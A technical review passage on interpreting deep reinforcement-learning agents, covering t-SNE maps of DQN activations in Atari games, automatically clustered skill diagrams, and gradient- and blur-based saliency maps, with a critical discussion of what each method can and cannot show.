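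A second map combined the two hours of the agent's play with half an hour of play by a human, all passed through the same network. The human's states and the agent's formed similar structures and overlapped in places. Mnih and colleagues concluded that what the network had learned also applies to play other than its own. The overlap is evidence that the network responds sensibly to more than the states its own play produces, since unfamiliar states could easily have formed a separate cluster. It doesn't show that the network's values for the human's states were accurate.

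### Reading 120,000 dots by hand

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), which Greydanus and colleagues criticised for describing the policy from outside, mapped 120,000 states from trained DQN agents in each of three games: Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. The study first reduced the 512 activations for each state to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. It then ran a faster version of t-SNE, because 120,000 points form about 7.2 billion pairs, too many for the original algorithm. The faster version, from *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014), approximates the forces between points and can handle millions of them.

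A map of uncoloured dots reveals very little about an agent, and most of the work went into labelling it. The researchers wrote programs to extract facts from each screen, such as the position of the ball, the number of missing bricks or the oxygen left. They could colour the map by any of these, by the value estimate, or by the time in the game. Clicking on a dot showed its screen, and two buttons stepped forwards and backwards through the game. They also made a three-dimensional map with arrows from each state to the next.

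In Breakout, three neighbouring clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. They differed in whether the ball was heading for the tunnel, on the right, or bouncing back after hitting bricks. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed until the tunnel was finished, and the predicted value rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. On the three-dimensional map, every path out of the digging clusters passed through a single point. The clusters beyond it held the states after the breakthrough, separated by whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent has a two-stage policy of digging first and then keeping the ball above the wall for as long as it can.

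One small cluster puzzled the researchers until they looked at its screens. A bug in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console, sometimes lets the ball pass through the tunnel before the tunnel is finished. The network's activations for these moments formed their own cluster, and its value estimates for them were as high as for the other tunnel states. The researchers took this as a sign that the representation reflects how the game works and not only its pixels. The cluster doesn't prove this, because a ball past the wall is visible in the pixels, and a network that had only learned to associate a ball there with points would treat these screens the same way.

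Colouring the Breakout map by time showed a weakness in the agent, which kept returning to states with only a few bricks left. In these states, the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of the bricks. A reward curve would show only that the score had stopped rising.

Seaquest was the game in which DQN did badly, scoring about 5,000 points against about 100,000 for human experts. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The player loses a life by surfacing without a diver and earns the large bonus only by surfacing with six. The map of the last hidden layer split mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had collected a diver. But the value estimates followed the oxygen and the number of enemies, and they didn't go up when a diver was available or on board. The agent never visited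 the bottom of the screen and never carried more than two divers. It is unsurprising that the network didn't predict more reward for having a diver, because shooting earns reward at once, while the bonus for divers comes only after a long delay and clipping shrinks it in training.

Having a diver on board did change how the agent managed its oxygen. It kept shooting until the oxygen was nearly gone, then surfaced to refill. Without a diver, it hovered just below the surface, shooting, as the oxygen ran down, and did not come up. The map showed two ways into the refilling routine, depending on how much oxygen the agent had when it picked up the diver, and one main way out. In another part of the map, the agent surfaced to refill while it still had plenty of oxygen, so it had learned the routine imperfectly.

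In Pacman, the clusters followed the number of bricks left to eat and the agent's position in the maze. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order (bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left) and at very regular times. In one cluster, the agent hid from the ghosts in a corner. In another, a bonus box worth 100 points was on the screen, and the network gave these states a lower value than one might expect. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, which makes the box count for no more than an ordinary brick during training.

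The maps also helped with debugging. DQN needs four screens at every step, so at the start of a game the program fills the missing ones with zeros. At the end of a game, the training target contains no future reward. It had been hard to check whether these two fixes worked. On the maps, all the final states lay together in one zone, as they should. The first states also formed isolated zones, but their value predictions were wrong, apparently because the blank screens made them look unlike any other states. The researchers suggested repeating the first real screen instead of using zeros, but did not test this.

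Someone who watched enough games would also notice the tunnel and the hiding place, but the map made it possible to search 120,000 states for repeated situations and see which ones the network treats alike. However, consecutive screens are nearly identical, so even an untrained network would produce strings and islands of dots, and the paper includes no map from before training for comparison.

The maps are also hard to read. In *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, who had all worked on the original maps, call reading one by hand tedious and say it needs "an experienced eye". A reviewer for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, complained that *Graying the black box* did not describe t-SNE and seemed to assume that the coloured clusters had an intuitive meaning. If an expert reviewer needed more explanation, people without training will need much more.

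### Turning clusters into a diagram of the policy

Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) concede in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* that the earlier claim to have observed skills on the map had no quantitative evidence. They use "skill" to mean a stretch of behaviour with a definite beginning and end, such as digging the tunnel. To address the lack of evidence, they used a program to find the clusters and then measured how well the result describes the agent.

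The program builds a model called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, or SAMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task. It lists the task's states, actions and rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A SAMDP replaces many thousands of states with about twenty clusters, and individual actions with skills that lead from one cluster to the next.

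The extended version of *Graying the black box* uses a toy maze to show why the clusters should come from the network's activations and not from the screen. An agent walks to a ball and carries it back. The two routes overlap, so clusters based on the agent's position mix the way out with the way home, and the diagram makes no sense. If the researchers mirror all the positions in which the agent already has the ball, the routes no longer overlap and the diagram becomes clear. They argue that DQN learns a representation that separates the situations in a game in the same way.

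For the Atari games, each state enters the clustering as three numbers: its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and the network's value estimate. Baram and colleagues made the maps with a perplexity of 30 and 3,000 steps. The clustering method is a variant of K-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Ordinary K-means ignores time, so an agent might appear to hop between clusters at every step. The variant assigns the state at time t to the cluster i that minimises

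Σ ‖xₛ − μᵢ‖², summed over s from t − w to t + w

where μᵢ is the cluster's centre and w is the number of steps to look at on either side. A state then usually joins the same cluster as the states just before and after it.

Next, the program counts how often the agent moves between clusters. If the agent leaves a cluster 100 times, going to A 70 times, to B 25 times and to C 5 times, the diagram gets an arrow of 0.70 to A and one of 0.25 to B. C gets no arrow because the program drops anything below 0.1. The program also records the average length of each skill and the discounted reward collected on the way. Each cluster's value is the reward collected on the way to the next cluster plus the next cluster's value, discounted for the time the skill takes.

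In Breakout, the automatic clusters agreed with the ones the researchers had found by hand, and most had only a few arrows leading out. Ben Zrihem and colleagues used 20 clusters and looked two steps before and after each state. They averaged the screens in each cluster to see what it contained. The average for one cluster with a single main exit clearly showed the agent digging the left tunnel. The averages for two others with several exits were confused, and it is hard to say what skill, if any, those clusters represent.

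Different settings give different diagrams, so Zahavy and colleagues tried every combination of 15 to 25 clusters and w from 1 to 7. They ranked the candidates by four criteria:

- value error: how far the diagram's values are from the network's own;
- inertia: how spread out the states are within each cluster;
- intensity factor: how often the agent crosses between clusters compared with staying inside one;
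- entropy: how unpredictable the next cluster is.

They picked the candidate that came nearest to the top of all four lists. Then they built 10,000 diagrams from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen one on all the criteria.

Beating random clusters rules out pure chance, but it is a weak test. K-means is designed to minimise inertia, so it should do better on that criterion whatever the data. Considering neighbouring steps during clustering also helps to keep the agent inside a cluster, which improves the intensity factor. A tougher test would run the same clustering on an untrained network's activations, or on the raw screens. If the resulting diagrams scored as well, the clusters would reflect the game more than anything the network had learned.

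Other checks tested how well the diagram predicts the agent's results. Its values, which are computed from rewards and transitions, came out very similar to DQN's. This match wasn't guaranteed, although including the value estimate in the clustering must have helped. In most clusters, the agent also earned more reward in games where it more often took the exit with the highest value in the diagram.

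In the most practical check, the "eject" experiment, the researchers used 100 games to build a diagram of the agent's moves between clusters on the map, then estimated separate transition probabilities for the best and worst games. They then followed 60 new games and ejected each one as soon as the agent's moves looked more like those of the bad games. The games that were never ejected had average scores 36 per cent higher than the full set in Breakout, 20 per cent higher in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent higher in Pacman. Nobody took over the ejected games, so the higher averages come from leaving out games that were going badly, not from better play, although the researchers describe them as a performance gain. The result is still decent evidence that a diagram built from the map can warn of a poor game before it ends, at least in Breakout and Seaquest.

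None of these checks changes the game or the network, so they leave the main claim open. The diagram predicts where the agent tends to go next, but it doesn't establish that the network contains a unit of behaviour corresponding to "dig the tunnel", or that removing that unit would stop the digging.

*Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) builds on this approach to look for the phases of a walking cycle in simulated robots. It describes each moment by the robot's state and action together with the next state and action, maps these descriptions with UMAP (a newer relative of t-SNE), and clusters the result. Like a SAMDP, the finished picture shows which cluster follows which. Yasui and colleagues object that Zahavy's clusters left out this order in time, which is true of the hand-made maps but not of the SAMDP diagrams. Their own method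 uses no activations, so although it may describe the robot's gait very well, a handwritten controller with the same gait would produce the same picture.

### Maps during training

A t-SNE map is more informative when the researcher already knows what a good representation would look like. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a small task called Ring World, in which an agent steps clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of ten places. Only one place gives a signal and the rest look the same, so the agent has to remember how far it has moved since the last signal. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations forward from step to step as memory. If the memory works, the activations should form ten groups, one for each place.

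The researchers compared two ways of feeding the agent's last action into this memory. The additive network adds the action to the other inputs, and the multiplicative one has a separate set of weights for each action. After 300,000 training steps, the multiplicative network made smaller prediction errors. To find out why, Schlegel and colleagues recorded 1,000 further steps from each network and made t-SNE maps, coloured once by the agent's true place and once by its last action. The multiplicative network's dots clustered by place, while the additive network's split strongly by the last action, so the same place appeared in different parts of the map depending on how the agent had got there.

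The researchers made maps at several points during training to check whether the additive network was just slower and would merge these groups with more training. After 100,000 steps, the multiplicative network also separated its states by action, but by 300,000 it had mostly merged them. The additive network had still not merged them after 500,000. A learning curve would show one network ahead of the other, while the maps suggest what it had learned that the other hadn't. One weakness in the evidence is that Schlegel and colleagues trained 50 seeds of each network but printed maps for only a few. These included the median seed for each design and the additive network's best seed. In the median case, the additive network failed to separate the places at all.

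Other researchers have compared maps from before and after training, a comparison the Atari maps lacked. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) maps a network's activations for 10,000 evenly spaced positions in Pointmass, a simple simulated environment. Training the network only to predict its own next activations made it give different positions similar activations. Adding a training term that pushes the activations for different states apart preserved the layout much better. Because the true layout is known and the paper shows the map from before training, a reader can see what the training changed.

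*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) supplements its t-SNE maps with a numerical measure. It studies a program that learns to find its way through mazes, and whose network represents each position differently depending on how many steps ahead it is planning. The paper measures how well distances between these representations agree with walking distances in the maze, using a rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). When the program planned one step ahead, the correlation was 0.95 for positions up to eight steps apart and −0.01 for positions farther apart. When it planned 256 steps ahead, the correlation was 0.58 for the near pairs and 0.97 for the far ones. These figures are computed from the representations themselves, so any distortion in the t-SNE maps doesn't affect them.

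## How far can the clusters on a t-SNE map be trusted?

People who read a t-SNE map take a cluster to mean that the network treats those states alike. Mathematicians have mostly proved the converse, that known clusters in the data will appear on the map.

When the data contains well-separated clusters, t-SNE can be proved to show them. George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger proved that the dots of such a cluster draw together during early exaggeration, the opening phase that strengthens the attraction between dots. Their result left open the possibility that all the clusters shrink onto the same spot. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled this out for round clusters, in which any two members are about equally far apart, provided that points from different clusters are somewhat farther apart than that and no cluster is tiny.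 Under these conditions, by the end of the phase each dot almost certainly lies at least twice as far from the other clusters' dots as from those of its own.

t-SNE can separate clusters even when there are no clear gaps between them. A bell-shaped cloud in 512 dimensions has a radius of about 23, yet t-SNE can separate two such clouds whose centres are only about 5 apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By the same rough estimate, a random projection onto the page would separate them only if their centres were about 23 apart.

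An agent's activations may not meet these conditions, since consecutive game states tend to form strings rather than round clouds. Li and Mossel point out that the proofs also let the exaggeration factor grow with the number of points, whereas users keep it fixed. Even so, t-SNE is good at finding groups that exist.

### Faint clusters and strong ones can give the same map

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any map with clear clusters could also have come from data in which the same clusters are arbitrarily faint.

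The proof relies on a simple trick. Take the three neighbours from the previous section, at distances 1, 2 and 5, and add 100 to each squared distance:

| | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Squared distance plus 100 | 101 | 104 | 125 |
| Old distance | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| New distance | 10.05 | 10.20 | 11.18 |
| Neighbour probability, before and after (bandwidth 1) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.000005 |

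After 100 is added to every squared distance, the farthest neighbour is 1.1 times as far away as the nearest instead of 5 times, but the probabilities stay the same. Since exp(−(d² + 100)/2) equals exp(−50) × exp(−d²/2), the factor exp(−50) appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. The same happens at every bandwidth, so t-SNE also chooses the same bandwidths for a given perplexity. The rest of the algorithm depends only on the probabilities, so the two datasets have exactly the same possible maps.

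The silhouette score puts a number on what the map loses. For each point, it compares a, the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the cluster is tight and far from the others, and a score near 0 means it is barely separated from them. If a point's two nearer neighbours are in its own cluster and the farthest is in another, the shift lowers its score from 0.70 to 0.09.

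Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The impostor's clusters were far weaker, but its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The order of the neighbours was the same in both datasets, so t-SNE had preserved which points were closest but not by how much.

This property can be useful. If each of a network's 512 units adds a little independent noise, all the squared distances grow by roughly the same amount, and t-SNE largely removes the noise from the map. But the network's next layer computes from the activations themselves, not from neighbour probabilities, so a difference that looks large on the map may barely change the Q-values.

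The Atari researchers reduced their activations with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. But in Bergam and colleagues' tests, data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps after PCA.

Almost identical data can also give very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances by at most about 1 per cent. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew very different maps.

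### One extra point, and points that don't belong

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide real clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the average position of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map.

Adding a point at the centre of high-dimensional data can break up the clusters on a t-SNE map, because the new point is nearer to almost every other point than those points are to each other. In a 2,000-dimensional cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction, each point lies about 45 from the centre (the square root of 2,000), but two typical points lie about 63 apart. The new point therefore takes up a large share of most points' neighbour probability, leaving too little to hold the clusters together.

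Maps of real text were harder to disrupt. Halving the silhouette score for a map of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics took 220 such points. Nobody deliberately adds points like these to an agent's activations, but if one point in 401 can ruin a map, it is worth redrawing the map with some of the states left out.

t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measured how far the most remote point lies from the rest, as a multiple of the width of the rest. This ratio has no upper limit in the original data, but on a t-SNE map with many points it can never be much above 3.3, and in practice it seldom exceeds 0.2. This is because each point's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1, however far away the point is, so t-SNE assigns neighbours even to a very remote point and places it beside them. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in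 with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, nevertheless include finding outliers among the tasks that t-SNE suits. The disagreement is partly about words, because their outliers are often points whose cluster membership is doubtful, whereas Bergam's lie far from everything. A single bizarre state that makes an agent fail is an outlier of the second kind, so a t-SNE map is a poor place to look for it. A whole group of bizarre states can still stand out, as the emulator bug did on the Breakout map, because its members are one another's neighbours.

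### When everything is about equally far apart

Li and Mossel proved that if all the distances in the data are equal, the map that scores best on t-SNE's objective puts every point in the same place. Four or more points on a page can't all be the same distance from one another unless they coincide. Random points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, and Li and Mossel proved that, with a fixed bandwidth, the best map squeezes almost all of them into a tiny ball.

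Real maps don't look like this, and Li and Mossel offer three explanations:

- The dots may indeed lie very close together, with the main clusters still visible to anyone who zooms in.
- The picture may look good right after early exaggeration, and the later steps may then spoil it.
- The algorithm may stop at an arrangement that scores worse than the best one but is more informative.

Their experiments mostly support the first. They sampled 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE separated the caps cleanly, but the arrangement inside each cluster was close to meaningless, with dots placed beside others that had not been their neighbours on the sphere. The usual perplexity setting also counteracts the collapse. To give each point about 30 effective neighbours, the algorithm shrinks the bandwidths until tiny differences in distance matter a lot.

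In one of the best-known readings of an Atari map, the DQN researchers picked out neighbouring dots on the Space Invaders map whose screens looked different and suggested why the network might treat them alike. Their reading relies on the layout inside a cluster, where t-SNE is least reliable. How unreliable it is depends on how many independent ways the activations vary. In Li and Mossel's tests with whole spheres, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods fairly well in 2 and 3 dimensions, noticeably worse in 5, and worse still in 20. An Atari game probably varies in more than 3 ways but far fewer than 512, the number of activations for each state. Comparing those activations directly would show whether any particular pair of states is close.

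### How people misread the maps

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that used dimensionality reduction to plot data. The most common use was comparing clusters, in 46 papers, and 34 gave a meaning to regions or axes. Most of the papers used PCA, whose axes and distances have meaning. But some authors read maps made with t-SNE, or the related method UMAP, in the same way, labelling the axes, dividing the plot into quadrants or treating the gap between two clusters as a measure of how much they differ. Papers also tended to leave out settings such as perplexity, so readers can't tell whether the authors tried several and kept the best-looking map.

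Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found that 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method. Several of the researchers they interviewed regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

*CRC-RL* (2023) introduces a new way to train an agent's visual representation and compares its t-SNE maps with those of CURL, an older method. It takes the new method's cleaner clusters and fewer outliers as a sign that the representation matches the agent's actions better. The maps can't support this conclusion, because t-SNE can make faint clusters look clean and tends to hide outliers whatever the data. The match is easy to measure without a map, for instance by counting how often neighbouring states in the representation lead to the same action.

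The user's settings also cause problems. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), who built *t-viSNE* to check such maps, list the known pitfalls, including clusters that appear even when the input is random. Perplexity matters most at the extremes. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE tries to keep each point close only to its nearest neighbour. If perplexity equals the number of other points, t-SNE gives them all equal weight, and the best map is again a single spot.

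A t-SNE map also depends on the starting positions of its points. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that every run of t-SNE or UMAP can give a different picture. Jeon and colleagues cite research that shows the starting positions strongly affect how faithful the map is and recommends starting from a PCA layout instead of random positions. This makes the map more stable and improves its overall arrangement, but it does not correct the additive shift.

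### What this means for maps of agents

Most of t-SNE's theory concerns independent points, but the states of a game follow one another in time. An Atari agent typically makes about 15 decisions a second, so a state's 30 nearest neighbours could all come from the same two seconds of play. At a perplexity of 30, the map might then show little more than the order of events. Zahavy and colleagues accounted for time in their clustering method, but their t-SNE step still ignored the order of the states.

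In a trial of *DRLViz* (2019), a tool for studying an agent's memory, an expert selected a cluster on a t-SNE map of the agent's hidden states. The cluster covered one unbroken stretch of time, and the expert took it to represent one of the agent's objectives, collecting the first item. That may be right, but any two-second stretch in which little changes would also form a cluster.

Screens that look alike can also form clusters that have little to do with the policy. Seaquest is a useful test, because whether the submarine can safely surface depends on the few pixels that show a diver on board. The map of the last hidden layer split partly on this detail. Visual similarity can't easily explain this split, so it is better evidence of learning than a split between, say, full and empty screens.

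A network's input can also create structure before the network learns anything. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up objects with a simulated robot arm, then plotted their activations with PCA. In the trained networks, states with similar rewards lay close together. Some agents received a compressed code, learned beforehand by a separate network, instead of the camera image. With this code as input, a policy network with random weights showed a similar level of structure, so the structure came from the code. An untrained network that received raw images did not show it. This is mildly encouraging for the Atari maps, since DQN also works from images, but the study covers only one robot task and uses PCA rather than t-SNE.

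Colours need the same caution, because researchers choose which quantity to colour by after seeing the layout and can try as many as they like. Anything that changes slowly during a game, such as the score, the oxygen level or the number of bricks left, will form smooth patches because consecutive states lie together. A patch of colour therefore doesn't prove that the network represents the quantity. A fairer test would choose the quantity in advance and check whether a state's neighbours from other games have similar values.

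Processing the activations before mapping them can also change the map. *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) maps the 512 activations of a DQN playing the shooting game Demon Attack twice, once unprocessed and once after a transformation learned from the order in which the states occurred. The first map looks scattered. The second has clearer clusters and brings together states that were far apart in the first, apparently because they lead to similar futures. The second map may be more useful, but it reflects how the game unfolds as well as what the network computes.

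### Can two agents' maps be compared?

Two t-SNE maps made separately have no common scale or direction, so the position of a cluster on one can't be compared with the position of a cluster on the other. Putting two agents' activations on one map doesn't help, because the units of separately trained networks don't correspond. Unit 17 might respond to the ball in one network and to nothing in particular in the other.

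*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) presents a public collection of agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games. Such, Madhavan and colleagues wrote in it that it was unclear how to compare agents on a t-SNE map of their activations. As a first attempt, they replaced the activations with the contents of the console's memory, 1,024 bits that describe the state of the game and mean the same thing for every agent. They then ran t-SNE once on the combined states from all the agents.

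On the t-SNE map for Seaquest, agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, overlapped with agents trained by evolution strategies, which improve a network by testing random changes to its weights. Ape-X, a more powerful relative of DQN, reached a different region. Videos of the agents matched the map, with the A2C and evolution strategies agents stuck in the same mediocre way of playing. A separate test, in which an image classifier had to guess from a screen which algorithm was playing, also matched it. In Seaquest, the classifier mostly confused A2C, evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm with one another.

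The shared map allows a fair comparison of the states the agents visit, but not of their networks. Two agents could visit the same states for different reasons and overlap completely. To compare the networks without a map, a researcher could feed the same few thousand screens to both, list each screen's 30 nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many the two lists share.

### Checks that would support a claim

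Suppose a researcher claims, based on a few clusters, that a Breakout network has a distinct internal state for digging the tunnel. Five checks would make the claim much more credible.

1. Repeat the map with different starting positions and perplexities, and leave out some of the states at random. Then repeat it with agents trained from different seeds, because a cluster that appears in only one agent says little about the algorithm. Such and colleagues trained at least three agents per game with each of the algorithms they ran themselves.

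2. Make the same map from the raw screens. If the digging states form a cluster there too, their pixels are enough to explain it, and the network's map is no evidence that anything was learned.

3. Make the map from the same network before training, feeding it the screens that the trained agent saw. The Atari Model Zoo includes untrained copies for the algorithms its creators trained, so this check costs very little. It isn't possible for the zoo's DQN and Rainbow agents, which came from another collection with only the final networks.

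4. Look for the cluster in the original 512 activations. The diagrams of skills in the previous section came from clustering the t-SNE coordinates together with the value estimate, so they may have inherited the map's distortions. A silhouette score is a start, but noise can make it low even when the groups are real. It is more telling to take each digging state, find its nearest neighbours in other games, and see how many of them are digging states too. Using other games also removes the problem of consecutive frames.

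5. Change something and see whether the network and the agent respond as the claim predicts.

The last check is the hardest to do in Atari games. Such and colleagues note that changing a game's rules means programming in the console's assembly language, although changing what the agent sees is easy. Editing the screen would be enough for Seaquest, where the agent surfaces for air with a diver on board and stays below without one. A researcher could wait until the oxygen is low, then paint out the few pixels that show the diver for the next few seconds. If the network uses this detail, its activations should move to the region of the map without divers, and the submarine should stay down. The edited screen would also look like one the agent meets in ordinary play, so a change in behaviour would be hard to blame on an unfamiliar picture.

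## How is a saliency map of an agent computed, and what has it revealed?

You can test whether a detail of a Seaquest screen, such as the diver, affects the agent's output by painting it out. A saliency map is a rough, automatic version of this test for every part of the screen.

Of the 32 works on saliency maps that Saulières lists, 7 use gradients and 10 alter the input and measure how the output changes. The other 15 mostly rely on attention modules, parts of a network that give each region of the image a weight. The weights themselves serve as a saliency map, but this method can't be used on existing agents that lack such a module, like DQN.

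### Gradients

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises a Q-value by 0.002, the gradient, or rate of change, for that pixel is 0.2. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out the weight changes during training, can also compute these gradients by running from an output back to the input. DQN's input is four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for each of them, so gradient maps take very little compute. Jacobian saliency is named after the Jacobian, the table of gradients for every output and every input.

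Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such maps to compare two parts of a new kind of DQN. Their network splits each Q-value into the state value, V(s), and an advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual play. Separate streams of layers compute the two, and each stream gets its own map:

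value map: |∂V(s)/∂s|

advantage map: |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage

In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright over the score and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost dark when the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly ahead, which makes sense because steering matters little when no car is close.

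An ordinary DQN has no such split, which makes its maps harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest, after training with Double DQN, the average gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Since nearly all of a Q-value reflects how good the situation is, its gradient map probably shows mostly what makes the situation good or bad, and very little about why the agent went left instead of right.

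### The score at the top of the screen

In the best-known finding from gradient maps, Zahavy and colleagues overlaid the gradients of DQN's value estimate on screens from several Atari games and found them bright over the digits of the score. They suspected that this explained why the best Breakout agents of the time stopped at around 450 points. The maximum is 896, earned by clearing two walls of bricks worth 448 each, and the screen looks exactly the same for both walls except for the score. An agent that had overfitted to the digits might therefore fail to apply what it had learned on the first wall to the second.

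The maps are decent evidence that the digits affect the value estimate, but it is much less clear that the digits explain the failure on the second wall. If unfamiliar digits raised or lowered all the Q-values by the same amount, the agent would play exactly as before. Using the digits is also reasonable, because on the first wall they show how many points are left to win. Training an agent that never sees the score would be the right test, which Zahavy and colleagues suggested but left for later work.

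The researchers also printed gradient maps for three Seaquest screens on which a diver was waiting. On one, the map was bright over the diver, and the agent was shooting at the diver. On another, the map was bright over both the diver and an enemy, and on the third it was not bright over the diver. The researchers took this to mean that the agent had never learned what divers are for and sometimes treated them as enemies. This is consistent with the agent's value estimates, which did not rise when a diver was available, but three screens is a small sample.

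### Why gradient maps are hard to read

A gradient describes how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the agent's output. Greydanus and colleagues point out that altering a screen along its gradient, the direction that moves the output most, tends to produce an image unlike any real screen. In their comparison, gradient saliency maps show scattered specks where a person would hope to see a ball or a paddle.

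A saliency map can be misleading even when its bright area is in roughly the right place. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, trained six DQN agents on Breakout and found that the gradients peaked close to the ball but not on it. They argue that the gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the predicted return most steeply, since brightening a dark pixel beside the ball is a little like moving the ball there. The gradient maps also did not highlight the tunnel through the bricks for any of the six agents, although all of them had learned to dig one.

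### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the minute change with a larger one that makes sense as a picture. They blur a small patch of the screen and leave the rest alone. For a patch centred on position (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + B · M

where I is the original frame, B is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each pixel separately. The mask is a bell-shaped bump around (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If it peaks at 1, the pixel in the centre takes its blurred value, a pixel 5 away is 61 per cent blurred, and one 10 away only 14 per cent.

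Blurring the patch mostly removes information. If the ball is in the patch, the agent has less precise information about where it is. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but it would add edges and a new colour that the network might react to.

The program then runs the network on the altered frame. If u stands for the logits before the blur and u′ for the logits after it, the patch's score for the policy is

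S_π = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

with the sum running over all the actions. A second score covers the value estimate:

S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

Repeating this across the frame gives two maps, which the researchers coloured blue for the actor and red for the critic. They used logits instead of probabilities because logits gave sharper maps. Only the current frame changes, while the network's memory of earlier frames stays the same.

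This method takes far more computation than a gradient. Greydanus and colleagues centred a blurred patch on every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each needing its own pass through the network. An episode of 2,000 frames therefore takes 512,000 extra passes. Centring a patch on every pixel would take 12.8 million and hardly improve the maps, because neighbouring patches overlap so much. The same passes produce both the actor's and the critic's maps.

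The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't show whether a patch made an action more or less attractive, because squaring removes the sign.

### A bright patch that changes nothing

If an agent has three actions with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and blurring a patch of the input changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and −1.0, the differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0. The patch's score is half the sum of their squares, ½ × (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40. Blurring the patch also lowers the probability of the first action from 79 to 54 per cent, so the patch clearly matters to the agent's choice.

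Now suppose that blurring another patch raises all three logits by 1. The score is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, almost four times as high. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't change, and the map would be brightest at a patch that has no influence on what the agent does.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to fix this. It counts only effects that are specific to the action the agent chose. The calculation has three steps:

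1. Turn the agent's scores for the actions into softmax probabilities (Puri and colleagues start from Q-values) and measure how far the chosen action's probability falls when the input changes. Call this Δp.
2. Leave out the chosen action and compare the relative probabilities of the others before and after. If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, let K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 when the other actions keep their proportions and shrinks as they shift.
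3. Combine the two with a harmonic mean, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either number is low.

Using the same starting logits, the two methods compare like this:

| Effect of the blur | New logits | Probability of chosen action (was 0.79) | Blur score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts the chosen action | 1.2, 0.9, −1.0 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Raises everything | 3.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 0 |
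| Makes the third action attractive | 2.0, 0.5, 2.0 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.41 |

The two kinds of score are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a column. SARFA correctly gives zero to the patch that raises the value of every action. Puri and colleagues also want a map to ignore parts of the input that affect only the other actions, but in the last row the formula only lowers the score of such a part from 0.50 to 0.41. Whether a map should ignore these parts is debatable, because something on the screen that makes the third action a bad idea is arguably part of the reason the agent chose the first.

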